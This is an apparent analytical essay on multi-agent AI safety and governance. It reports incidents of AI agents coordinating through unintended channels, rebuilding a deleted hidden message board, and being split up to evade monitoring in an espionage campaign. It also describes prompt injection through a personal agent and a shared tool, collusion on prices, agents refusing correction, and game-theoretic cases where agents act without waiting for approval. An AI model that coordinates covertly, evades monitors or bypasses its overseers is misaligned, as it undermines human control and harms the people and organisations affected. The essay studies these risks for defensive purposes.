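The Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in *New Report*, its February 2025 announcement of the taxonomy, that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. Eighteen months later, William Anderson, a research strategist at the foundation, argued in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that several of the predicted threats had become real. He cited three incidents. OpenAI agents attacking another company, Hugging Face, coordinated through channels nobody had intended for coordination. Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. A hacking group known as GTG-1002 divided an espionage campaign among Claude agents.

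Anderson's first lesson is that safety is often "non-compositional", meaning that a group can lack a safety property that every member has. He cites a formal result that agents that each accept correction may not accept it as a group. A group can also have dangerous abilities that no member has. GTG-1002 had Claude break the campaign into harmless-looking pieces and gave them to other Claude agents, and Anthropic's monitoring missed the campaign as a whole.

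That incident is evidence against judging agents one at a time. It is weaker evidence about whether an organisation can control its own agents, because the hackers ran the orchestration and it worked as they intended. Anthropic supplied the model but did not control how the hackers divided up the work. An insurer can see every step of its own claims system, whereas a model supplier may see only fragments of what a customer is building.

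The second lesson concerns failures that affect many agents at once. Anderson worries more about agents that behave well until something in their surroundings sets them off than about an agent that pursues one hidden goal everywhere, a common subject in discussions of dangerous AI. His reason is that whatever sets off one copy of a model is likely to set off the others. The trigger might be an idea that passes from agent to agent, or something in a shared environment, such as a file in a code repository where thousands of agents work. He cites an experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues in which the spread of ideas between agents was easy to stop, though he suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate.

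Shared errors matter for oversight even when every hard limit holds. An insurer might employ enough people to review the ten cases a day that its monitor usually flags. If a software update makes every assessor agent misread the same clause, the monitor could flag thousands of bad verdicts in one morning, or none if it misreads the clause too. Anderson recommends that monitors always run on a different model from the agents, preferably one from a different model family.

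His third and most speculative lesson is that rogue groups will tend towards more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. He gives three reasons. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more help, so it has more reason to recruit others. Within a group, an agent that picks up an ambitious goal will try harder to spread it. And when people or accidents break up rogue groups, the most persistent ones survive.

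These mechanisms are plausible, but each has a gap. An agent may look for help because its task is hard, even if its goal is modest. The OpenAI agents mostly sought each other out after getting stuck, and the group's goal never grew beyond getting the answers to its test, which is why Anderson himself calls the evidence mixed. Persistence doesn't establish ambition either, because a group that keeps reviving a hidden message board may have no goal beyond getting the board's contents.

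The fourth lesson is that these problems may be hard to fix through training. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator helped make them defer to other agents, including ones with no authority over them, so this training may also make them easy to recruit. Agents trained to resist other agents may instead cling to their own task, refuse correction, or fight, as some Anthropic agents did when researchers gave them conflicting goals. Anderson doubts that a model grader would solve this, because agents that earn rewards for bad behaviour have a reason to hide it from the grader.

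All four lessons rest on few cases. OpenAI had also deliberately switched off its monitoring during the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, so we can't tell from the attack whether working monitors would have caught the agents. But the attack does show that agents can find ways to coordinate that their designers did not plan for, and supporters of oversight at the orchestration layer have to account for this when deciding what the layer must cover.

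### What "emergent agency" could mean

Emergent agency sounds the most alarming of the seven risk factors but has the least evidence. Hammond and colleagues call their discussion of it "necessarily quite speculative", and it is the only factor for which they give no case study. They knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents. They illustrate the idea with a termite colony, which builds a mound although no single termite could build one or plausibly has that goal.

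They also apply the idea unevenly. They define an emergent behaviour as more than an accumulation of what the parts do, and their example of mere accumulation is the pair of models that produced vulnerable code 43% of the time. Elsewhere they use the same experiment to illustrate dangerous abilities that a group has and its members lack. Both descriptions are defensible, but an attacker who gives the hard steps to one model and the forbidden steps to another has divided up a job, and we can explain that without supposing that the pair has become an agent.

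In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List sets three conditions for being an agent. An agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on those preferences in light of how it represents the world. List thinks that firms, courts and states can meet these conditions. He argues that social scientists can't explain what such bodies do without treating them as agents, and that we have provisional grounds for believing in whatever our best explanations require. Hammond and colleagues use a weaker test. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they ascribe goals to a group whenever doing so helps predict its behaviour.

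Others reject group agency altogether. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) recounts the philosopher H. D. Lewis's argument, made after the Second World War, that only individuals act and that talk of collective action is at most shorthand.

Even List doesn't think that coordination is enough to make a group an agent. Workers on strike act together and may share an intention, but only the individual workers are agents. By that standard, a thousand AI agents that swap tips on a message board are not yet a group agent. The claims system probably isn't one either, even though it has records, objectives and the power to pay, because its routing code and the behaviour of its few agents adequately explain what it does.

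*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) offers a way to measure how much a group of language models works as an integrated unit rather than a loose collection. The measure is useful, but a group can be integrated without having goals of its own.

### A decision that no agent would make

The best argument that a group can have a view of its own comes from voting. Suppose the insurer replaces its single assessor with three, and tells them to pay a claim if, and only if, the policy covers the cause of the damage and the invoice is genuine. With $p$ for the first condition, $q$ for the second and $r$ for "pay", the rule is

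$$r \leftrightarrow (p \land q)$$

The assessors disagree about a claim as follows:

| | Does the policy cover the cause? ($p$) | Is the invoice genuine? ($q$) | Pay? ($r$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assessor B | Yes | No | No |
| Assessor C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each assessor is consistent, the majority accepts both conditions for paying and refuses to pay. Philosophers call this inconsistency the discursive dilemma. Philip Pettit, in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (2001), describes the choice it forces on a group. The insurer pays if the members vote on the premises and let the conclusion follow, but refuses if they vote directly on the conclusion.

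Other voting rules share majority voting's problem. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004), by List and Pettit, cites a theorem they proved in 2002. The theorem covers any voting rule that accepts every consistent set of opinions from each member, counts all members equally, and settles every question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question. For linked questions like these, such a rule will sometimes give an inconsistent or incomplete set of answers. A group that wants to be consistent has to give up one of those features, for example by letting its answers on the premises determine its answer on payment.

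With a third condition, that the customer had paid the premium, the group can reach a decision that every member rejects. If assessor A rejects only the first condition, B only the second and C only the third, each condition passes by two votes to one. A vote on the premises therefore leads the insurer to pay, although all three assessors think it should refuse. Someone who tried to predict the insurer's decision by asking each assessor what they would do with the claim would get it wrong.

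Defenders of the instrument view reasonably reply that the insurer chose the voting rule. The orchestrator applies the rule in a few lines of code, and the same answers always lead to the same decision. The result may be surprising, but the insurer specified it and can change it.

The insurer can work out which rule suits it better. In the two-condition case, suppose that each assessor answers each question correctly 80% of the time and that all mistakes are independent. The insurer then pays about 80% of valid claims if the assessors vote on the premises, and about 70% if they vote on the conclusion. When the policy covers the damage but the invoice is forged, it pays about 9% of claims under the first rule and about 7% under the second. An insurer might choose the first rule if it cares most about honest customers, or the second if it cares most about fraud. But if the assessors are copies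 of one model and always make the same mistakes, they never disagree, and the insurer pays 64% of valid claims and 16% of forged ones under either rule. The blind spots that worry Bisconti and colleagues would then matter far more than the voting rule.

The reply works less well when nobody chose a rule for combining the agents' answers. Three agents might argue in a shared channel until one of them gives way, or a model orchestrator might read three reports and form an overall impression. The group still reaches a decision, but no code determines how, and the method may change from one run to the next. An organisation that wants to rely on the instrument view therefore has a reason to combine its agents' answers with fixed code, for example by counting votes.

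The voting rule also affects who is responsible. If the insurer pays a claim that every assessor would have refused, blaming an assessor makes no sense. List argues that people can be responsible for what a group does if they knowingly carried it out, authorised it, or designed the organisation. Whoever chose the insurer's voting rule could be responsible as a designer. But List doubts that holding such people responsible always accounts for the whole harm. He discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found carelessness throughout the company, yet the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the disaster. List tentatively suggests that some AI systems, like some companies, could bear responsibility themselves. That would do little for a customer who wants money back unless the system owned something or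 someone had agreed to pay on its behalf.

### Agency and control are separate questions

People who warn about emergent agency often confuse whether a group is an agent with whether anyone can control it. A group can be an agent that people are able to control, and it can also be uncontrollable without being an agent.

In the flash crash, trading programs responded to prices, their trades moved the prices, and the programs responded again. This feedback explains the crash without assuming that the market was an agent with its own goal. The lack of a collective goal didn't make the crash any easier to control in the minutes it lasted. A temporary halt in trading helped, and a halt works whether or not the traders form a group agent.

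However, a group agent may obey the rules imposed on it. List's standard examples include firms, and most firms usually obey the law, partly because governments can fine them or withdraw their permission to operate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the possibility that AI agents could form group agents such as fully automated corporations. Some might emerge unplanned from markets, while developers might deliberately orchestrate others. A deliberately orchestrated corporation could have beliefs and goals in List's sense and still be unable to make a payment that its orchestration layer forbids.

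Whether a group is an agent affects which controls are likely to work, although it doesn't settle whether oversight has failed or whether the group is safe. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) explains that calling something goal-directed is a claim about what it would have done in different circumstances. If a group causes a problem through one channel without pursuing a goal, closing that channel may be enough. If it is pursuing a goal, it may look for another way, so overseers have to consider every route to the same result.

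An overseer could test whether agents are pursuing a goal as a group by closing one of their communication channels and watching what happens. OpenAI did something similar when it unknowingly cleared the agents' hidden message board, and the agents eventually set it up again. This looks like a group persisting in a goal, but separate agents that were each seeking the same answers could equally have rebuilt the board, and in either case deleting it was not enough to stop them.

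## The case that orchestration oversight is necessary but covers only part of the problem

People who take a position between the two described so far want strong controls in the orchestration layer. But an organisation can close a communication channel only if it controls the channel, so they think these controls cover less and less of what matters as agents begin to deal with agents that somebody else runs.

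Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, give the most detailed version of this view. Their framework sorts systems into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations follow agreed rules. In open environments, there is no central authority. An organisation's tier depends on where it chooses to run its agents, not on how capable they are. Each tier also has the kinds of failure found in the one before it.

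### One organisation in charge

The claims system described earlier is in the first tier, because the insurer can apply any control in the orchestration layer to every agent without anyone else's permission. Reid and colleagues think the organisation can put controls in place for most failures in this tier. But they list many such failures, including cascading errors, false agreement among similar models and reviewers who can't keep up, so singular governance is not automatically safe.

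One of these failures is context leakage, in which a model reveals one person's information to another. Developers train most models to talk with one user at a time, and a model that handles several people's data has no reliable way to track who may know what. Reid and colleagues cite tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models summarising meetings leaked private information about 40% of the time, despite explicit instructions to protect it. Those tests date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may do better. However, a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues found that models still get much worse at withholding information as conversations get longer.

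Suppose two neighbours claim for damage from the same leak. If the assessor handles both claims in one context, it may quote one neighbour's policy to explain why the other's claim was refused. The insurer can prevent this by giving the assessor a fresh context for each claim. But the assessor then can't notice that both neighbours have claimed for the same carpet, so the insurer needs another check to catch duplicate claims.

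Full authority doesn't guarantee that the insurer can find the cause of a failure either. Better records help when the log is incomplete or the decisive step is hard to spot. In other cases there is no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. The insurer can then blame only the whole group of agents, and it still doesn't know what to change.

The obvious remedy is to test the assembled system before using it, since safe agents can form an unsafe group. But such tests are expensive. If each of ten agents can be in any of five relevant states, the system has $5^{10}$, or almost ten million, combinations. Runs that start from the same combination can also end differently, so the insurer has to repeat them. To be 95% confident that a harm occurs in less than a share $p$ of runs, it needs $n$ runs without that harm, where

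$$(1-p)^n \leq 0.05, \qquad \text{or roughly} \qquad n \geq \frac{3}{p}$$

To show that a harm occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 claims, the insurer needs about 30,000 runs without that harm, and it has to start again when it changes a model. Even then, the result holds only if the test claims resemble real ones. Reid and colleagues find that existing methods rely on simplified simulations, which leaves a wide gap between what developers test and what happens in use.

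Singular governance therefore gives an organisation reach, but it can still fail on specification, recognition or timeliness. The tiers measure how far an organisation's authority extends, not how dangerous its system is. An agent that tells strangers a shop's opening hours is in the third tier but can do little harm, while an agent that trades a pension fund's shares may be in the first tier and could do much more.

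### When the customer sends an agent

The claims system leaves the first tier once a customer tells a personal AI agent to claim for a burst pipe, because the insurer doesn't govern that agent. The payment tool's limits still work. The intake form offers less protection, because the agent may fill in a missing date with a guess, making the form look complete. If the assessor refuses the claim, the agent could reword and resubmit it 50 times, which few customers would have the patience to do. The insurer can cap the number of attempts, but it can't test the customer's agent before it files a claim, read its log, or shut it down.

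An insurer may not even know that it is dealing with an agent. It could offer separate entrances for people and agents, but nothing forces an agent to use the right one, and capable agents increasingly get past the puzzles that websites use to keep machines out.

A system can also change tiers while running. The security company Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make a personal agent built on the open-source framework OpenClaw add a new chat connection. The agent then took messages from an attacker's Telegram bot. A fixed list of permitted connections blocks this attack, so an organisation needs orchestration controls even to stay in the tier it has chosen.

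Large companies may never have been in the first tier, because Reid and colleagues use "organisation" for any unit with its own authority, including a department or a team. If an insurer's claims and fraud departments each run agents and neither can change the other's, the company contains a small federated system.

### Agreed rules between organisations

A customer's agent falls under federated governance if the customer has logged in and accepted the insurer's terms, and the insurer can rely on the customer to follow them. Otherwise, the insurer has to treat the agent as part of an open environment.

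A federated system needs an agreement on matters such as liability and disputes, and shared infrastructure such as message formats and identity checks. The participants can write the rules together or accept a platform's rules. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries follow a common framework. In a 2025 trial run by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns without sharing customer data.

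Suppose the insurer joins an exchange where repair firms' agents bid for jobs and other insurers' agents negotiate shared losses. The insurer still governs its own agents, but the exchange governs what passes between companies.

A form can mislead even when it is complete. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent orders 18 units of coffee for delivery on 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier reads 18 crates on 3 July. Every field is filled in, and each agent has followed its own company's conventions. The exchange has to define units and the date format for everyone, and Reid and colleagues recommend joint tests to find differences that the definitions missed.

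Other failures come from conflicting interests. When a leaking pipe in one flat ruins the ceiling below, two insurers' agents may negotiate over who pays. One of them could exaggerate its evidence, or settle small cases honestly for months to earn trust and then cheat on a large one. This could happen without the insurer asking for it, because an agent told to minimise costs may work out the strategy itself. The exchange where they negotiate can publish each agent's record and appoint arbitrators, but human arbitrators work more slowly than the agents.

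Repair firms' agents might also learn, by watching one another's bids, that undercutting is never profitable. Repair prices would then rise without the agents exchanging a message. Reid and colleagues point out that this failure is unusual because it benefits the organisations whose agents cause it. The four conditions for sufficient oversight concern whether a layer can stop a harm, and assume that whoever runs the layer wants to stop it. A repair firm that profits from high prices has little reason to look for collusion by its own agent. This is a good reason not to leave each company to govern its own agents, so the exchange has to require monitoring and compare bids across firms.

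Mistakes are also harder to undo. Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers and, partway through several days of negotiation, notices that it meant $10,000. It lowers the limit, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and agrees to a price above the new limit. The company can't roll back the seller's records, and the seller may already have shipped the goods. The company could have prevented this on its own by having the agent check its authority again before the purchase. A cooling-off period would have let it cancel afterwards, but the marketplace has to provide one.

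Investigators have to combine records from several companies to find out what went wrong. Each company can sign its part of the log, which lets the others detect later changes. The signature commits the company to its record but doesn't prove that the record was true when signed.

### Open environments

In the third tier, an agent may not know who owns the agent it is dealing with, or whether it is dealing with an agent at all. Reid and colleagues advise treating every counterparty as potentially hostile, however cooperative it seems, and describe two ways to operate under that assumption.

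An organisation can restrict its agent by giving it few tools, fixed procedures and a narrow job, but the agent can then do little beyond routine work. The insurer's hard limits work as well here as in the first tier because they don't depend on trusting anyone.

The alternative is to let a general-purpose agent deal with unfamiliar agents that follow the same voluntary standards. Under polycentric governance, several independent bodies might run registers of identities, reputations and tools, with none in overall charge. Much of this infrastructure is immature, and agents can attack it. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. A forger could register 50 agents as customers and repair firms and have them recommend one another. An insurer that checked their reputations would then find 50 satisfied parties. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify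 only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents.

An attack can also reach a company through a tool it shares with other companies. If the insurer's assessor uses a public weather service to check storm claims, an attacker who takes over the service can add hidden instructions to the forecasts, which would reach every other company that uses it. The insurer can treat the service's output as untrusted, but it can't repair the service or warn the other users, because it doesn't know who they are. No standards body has brought operators together to agree on how to halt such an attack across platforms, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it shut down a service that others relied on.

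The evidence for this tier is more mixed than for the others. Attacks through shared tools are well documented, but Reid and colleagues describe agents taking control of common infrastructure as a theoretical possibility that nobody has yet observed at scale. Agents already build a good deal of that infrastructure. The UK's AI Security Institute found signs of AI authorship in 6% of one common type of agent tool in early 2025 and in 62% a year later.

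### What supporters would add

Most proposals begin with identity, because an organisation can't ban or sue an agent that comes back under another name. In October 2026 the US standards agency NIST published ten tenets, under which each agent would have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and temporary access that is easy to withdraw. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the agency concedes that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that an official admitted the US government has no unified system for identifying agents across its agencies.

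Agent identification is further along in payments. Mastercard launched a service in Australia in January 2026 that lets the merchant and the banks recognise when an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase. But on the open internet, nobody issues agent identities that everyone trusts. Withdrawing an identity is also hard when no central body can reach everyone who might check it. Current systems get around this by making credentials expire quickly, which works poorly for long-running agents.

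The best argument for tying agents to owners is legal. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone can watch an anonymous agent in perfect detail and still have nobody to take to court. A victim needs evidence that links the action to an agent and the agent to a person or company. The paper describes a national system in China that its authors helped build and that is planned to launch in the third quarter of 2026. One government agency knows who the owners are, and another knows which agent belongs to which pseudonym. Businesses see only that an agent has a verified owner, and an authority that wants the name has to compel both agencies. The paper acknowledges that the system offers no protection against a state that compels both, and that the registered owner may be a front for someone else.

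*AI Identity* (2026) explains that a credential can identify an agent but can't guarantee how it will behave, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. A register can't fix this, and it can't settle who is liable either. The review finds that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents. If a repair firm's agent invoices an insurer for work that nobody did, the insurer may know whom to sue and still face a long argument over whether the firm is responsible.

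Supporters would also test whole systems, including agents from different owners. A test might make one agent unavailable or corrupt its output, then check whether the rest of the system keeps the failure from spreading. The insurer can't run such a test on a customer's agent. It can build imitations, but they will be only as realistic as its guesses about what customers use. Test results also go out of date. A booking agent that passed its tests alongside a handful of competitors may, six months later, be competing with dozens for the same few slots.

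The insurer can use a variety of models today, but their errors are less independent than one might hope. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of over 350 models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The insurer also can't choose its counterparties' models, and those counterparties are likely to buy from the same few suppliers.

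Training agents to behave well among other agents might address the problem closest to its source, but it is the least developed proposal. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observe that alignment work has mostly concerned general values or a particular user's wishes. They expect developers will have to adapt it to interactions between agents, but don't say how. Anderson's warning applies here because training that makes agents cooperative may also make them easy to recruit.

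### A market for agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind combine many of these safeguards in a design for a market. They worry about "patchwork AGI", a general intelligence that forms when narrower agents hire one another. For example, one agent might find a company's filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, producing a financial report that none could produce alone. With enough such combinations, a group could match people at every kind of task even if no single model had shown dangerous abilities in a test. Since central oversight of such a group may be impossible, they want the market's rules to provide much of the control. The same rules could govern agents that were each generally intelligent, so the design doesn't depend on their forecast.

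Agents would trade inside a controlled economy with guarded links to the outside world. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which the design builds on, calls the amount of influence passing in either direction "permeability". A fully sealed economy would be worthless, but every opening that makes it useful could also let harm out.

Inside, prices would discourage behaviour that harms others. An agent that filled a shared database with near-copies of existing entries would pay a high fee, because clutter makes searching worse for everyone. Circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when, for example, transactions suddenly surged. The thresholds would be secret, since agents could otherwise learn to stay just below them.

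Before taking on a high-stakes job, an agent would also deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Suppose a repair firm can gain $g$ by padding an invoice, the overseer catches padding with probability $p$, and a firm that is caught loses both the gain and a bond $B$. Padding doesn't pay, on average, if

$$B > \frac{(1-p)\,g}{p}$$

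If cheating gains €300 and has a 10% chance of being caught, the bond has to exceed €2,700 to deter it. If the overseer also wrongly condemns 1% of honest jobs, an honest firm loses about €27 per job on average and will raise its prices or leave. With a 50% chance of being caught, a bond of just over €300 would be enough. Bonds therefore make good detection more effective but are a costly substitute for it. They also work mainly through the owner, because losing money may mean nothing to an agent, but the firm that supplied the money can switch to an agent that doesn't pad invoices.

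Besides the market rules, the design includes minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring with independent human overseers, and outside institutions such as courts and insurers. Tomašev and colleagues don't expect any single layer to be enough, and they assume the layers will fail for mostly unrelated reasons. This assumption may be optimistic, because AI systems would judge whether agents had fulfilled their contracts, decide who lost a bond and help monitor the market. If those systems all ran on similar models, one trick might defeat several layers.

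Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single powerful AI, because overseers can regulate transactions between agents more easily than one model's opaque internal process. This is the reverse of the critics' argument, and it is partly right, because each handoff is a place to put a check. But checking a message helps only if the overseer can interpret it, and the agents' internal processes remain as opaque as before. The paper's own proposal requires agents to meet alignment standards and be interruptible before they can enter the market.

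Much of the design is still a research agenda. Tomašev and colleagues also acknowledge that safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so agents that skip them may attract more customers. Safety certificates could help if customers paid more for certified agents, but the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance.

### The same method at a larger scale?

Much of what this camp proposes is orchestration oversight run by somebody else. An exchange that checks identities, enforces message formats and halts trading does for many companies what the insurer's orchestration layer does for one. The earlier proof about hard limits also applies. If agents can make binding deals only through the exchange, and the exchange never permits a deal that breaks a given limit, no combination of agents can break it, whoever owns them. But while the insurer can impose any rule on its own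 agents, the exchange can bind only companies that join, and they can trade elsewhere if its rules are too strict.

The remaining proposals work differently, as the table shows.

| Safeguard | What it acts on | Is it orchestration oversight? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks, message formats, circuit breakers | Access and messages | Yes, at the scale of an exchange |
| Arbitration, liability, bonds | The agents' owners | No, although software can hold a bond or record evidence |
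| Tests of whole systems | What designers know before they write the rules | No, but the results improve the rules |
| Diversity of models | Which agents take part | Partly, because an orchestrator can choose among models but can't make their errors independent |
| Training for dealings with other agents | How agents tend to behave | No |

Few of these measures compete with orchestration oversight. An insurer can keep its €2,000 ceiling, buy its monitor from a different developer and sign an arbitration agreement without weakening any of them. In open environments, however, it faces a choice between a locked-down agent, which needs no trust but can do little, and a general-purpose agent, which can do much more but depends on registers that the insurer doesn't run. The insurer could use one of each, but it can't give a single agent the advantages of both.

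A failure at the centre also does more damage in a larger system. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might take control of the infrastructure that enforces the market's rules. An attacker who took over the insurer's orchestration layer could raise the limit on that insurer's payments. An attacker who took over the exchange could switch off the checks for every member, or cut off honest companies by cancelling their agents' identities.

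## Whether controllable agents add up to a controllable system

A developer who has checked that every agent keeps to its limits and stops when told can conclude that the whole system does the same only for compositional properties, which a group is sure to have whenever each member has them. "Never makes a payment over €2,000" is compositional, because if every agent obeys the rule, the system can't make a bigger payment. But a system can break the rule "Pays out at most €10,000 a day" even when each agent obeys it, because six agents that each pay out €2,000 in a day pay out €12,000 in total.

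Software that sees every payment can easily enforce a daily total, even though testing each agent separately doesn't guarantee that the group will stay within it. Critics of relying on the orchestration layer think most safety properties are like the daily total. If they are right, agents passing their own tests isn't enough reason to trust the whole system. But this counts against the orchestration layer only where the layer can't check the group as a whole.

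### Permissions that are safe only apart

The payment agent in the claims system can send money only to the bank account named in the policy. Suppose the insurer adds a service agent that can update this account when a customer changes banks but can't pay anyone. Neither agent alone can send money to a forger, but together they can if the forger gets the service agent to change the account and then files a claim.

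Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turns this kind of case into a theorem. The model lists a system's capabilities, along with rules saying that whoever has all of certain capabilities also gains another. The closure of a set of capabilities, written $\text{cl}$, is everything that the rules make reachable from it, and a set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Let $u_1$ be changing the account, $u_2$ paying the account on file, and $f$ paying a stranger, which is forbidden. The only rule is that $u_1$ and $u_2$ together give $f$. Then

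$$\text{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \qquad \text{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \qquad \text{cl}(\{u_1, u_2\}) = \{u_1, u_2, f\}$$

Two agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. They do seem to matter in practice. In two public collections of tasks that agents carried out with several tools, 42.6% of the tasks had a step that needed more than one capability at once. Most such steps are presumably harmless, like a flight booking that needs both a price and a visa check, so the figure doesn't measure how often combinations are dangerous.

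The same theory supports oversight at the orchestration layer, because software can pool all the agents' capabilities and compute the closure of the whole set. This is fast, taking time roughly proportional to the size of the rulebook. The layer could run the check whenever the insurer added an agent, and refuse any addition that made something forbidden reachable. (Spera has a commercial interest in the method, since a provisional patent covers it.) Like any rule, though, the check would catch the forger's route only if somebody had already noted that changing an account and then paying it amounts to paying a stranger.

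Agents that write and run their own programs are harder to check. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, count a program as dangerous if it behaves like a known dangerous program, even if its code is different. They imagine an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will do harm requires predicting whether the first program finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. For real agents, which have limited memory and running time, the question can be answered in principle, but in the worst case finding the answer is intractable. Franco and Gershenson also conclude that agents proved safe separately can be unsafe together.

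These results rule out any perfect method of certifying agents or recognising dangerous programs. They don't affect hard limits like the €2,000 ceiling, which is a reason to rely more on such limits than on vetting agents beforehand.

### Why a single agent waits for approval

Preventing harms that no rule covers depends heavily on whether agents are corrigible, meaning willing to wait for human approval and to accept correction or shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models when an agent would have a reason to be corrigible.

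In the game, an agent is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person who oversees it. It can propose the action and wait for the person to approve it or switch the agent off. Or it can switch itself off. The action is worth $u$ to the person, and switching the agent off is worth 0. The agent's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure what $u$ is.

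If the person always decides correctly, the agent should wait for their decision. Suppose the agent's belief about $u$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu = 1$ and standard deviation $\sigma = 2$. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, while waiting is worth about 1.4 because the person allows good actions and stops bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse in this situation, and that it is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

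People make mistakes, though, and a car driving a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. To allow for this, the model has the person approve an action of value $u$ with probability

$$\pi(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u/\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how irrational the person is. At $\beta = 1$, they approve an action worth 1 about 73% of the time. At $\beta = 4$, they approve it only 56% of the time, and they approve an action worth −1 44% of the time.

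Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out exactly when an agent with a normally distributed belief waits:

$$|\mu| \leq \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

With $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 2$, the bound is 2 when $\beta = 1$, so the agent waits. When $\beta = 4$, the bound falls to 0.5 and the agent acts without asking. (If $\mu$ were −1, it would switch itself off.)

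The agent waits because it is uncertain, so it may stop waiting as it learns. If $\sigma$ falls from 2 to 1 while $\beta$ stays at 1, the bound falls from 2 to 0.5, and an agent that used to wait now acts, even though its goals and its overseer haven't changed. Language models don't calculate expected values like this, and they may defer or fail to defer for other reasons. The game is most useful for showing what can go wrong even when an agent wants only what its overseer wants.

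### Two agents that would each wait alone

Agrawal and colleagues extend the game to several agents that choose at the same time. They call an agent individually corrigible if it prefers waiting, or is indifferent, when all the other agents are off. For a group, they use the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no agent can gain by changing only its own. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and there is no equilibrium where an agent does better by acting or switching off than by waiting.

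An earlier version of the paper gives an example in which two nations each have an AI system that watches for cyberthreats. Both systems detect a flaw that threatens the world's undersea cables. Each system can respond at once, wait for its government, or switch off. Each cell lists the payoff to nation 1's system first, then the payoff to nation 2's.

| | System 2 acts | System 2 waits | System 2 is off |
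|---|---|---|---|
| **System 1 acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **System 1 waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **System 1 is off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If system 2 is off, system 1 gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it is individually corrigible. The table is symmetric, so the same is true of system 2.

If system 2 waits, system 1 gets 6 by waiting, 4 by acting and 0 by switching off. It is therefore an equilibrium for both systems to wait, and this is the best outcome for everyone. But if system 2 acts, system 1 gets 3 by acting and 2 by waiting, so it is also an equilibrium for both to act and get 3 each. The pair is incorrigible by the definition above because this second equilibrium exists.

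Which equilibrium the systems reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If system 1 thinks that system 2 will act with probability $q$ and otherwise wait, acting is worth $4 - q$ and waiting is worth $6 - 4q$, so system 1 acts if $q$ is above two thirds. That threshold is high, but two governments in a crisis may well be that suspicious of each other. Agrawal and colleagues chose the numbers to build intuition, and the example falls outside their formal framework.

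The published version replaces it with an example that should worry a company more, because the same person oversees both agents. Each agent controls an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either one. If both campaigns run, the company splits its budget, and the result is worth $0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2$. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. The manager's $\beta$ is 1, which makes the bound for a single agent 0.5, so each would wait if the other were off.

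If both agents wait, agent 1 expects a payoff of 0.39 and agent 2 expects 0.40. But agent 1 expects 0.41 if it launches while agent 2 waits, so it launches. Agent 2 then expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too, which lowers agent 1's expected payoff to −0.10. Both agents would do better if they both waited, but both launching is the only equilibrium in which neither chooses at random. Each agent launches to prevent the manager from running only the other's campaign.

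The example is fragile because both agents start just inside the bound, and a difference of 0.02 sets off the whole sequence. Still, neither agent is hostile to the manager, and both aim only for a good result for the company.

### Which groups stay corrigible

Agrawal and colleagues prove that individual corrigibility carries over to the group, whatever the agents believe, if the value of their actions simply adds up. Write $U(x, y)$ for what agent 1 expects when it chooses $x$ and agent 2 chooses $y$. With additive values,

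$$U(x, y) = U(x, \text{off}) + U(\text{off}, y)$$

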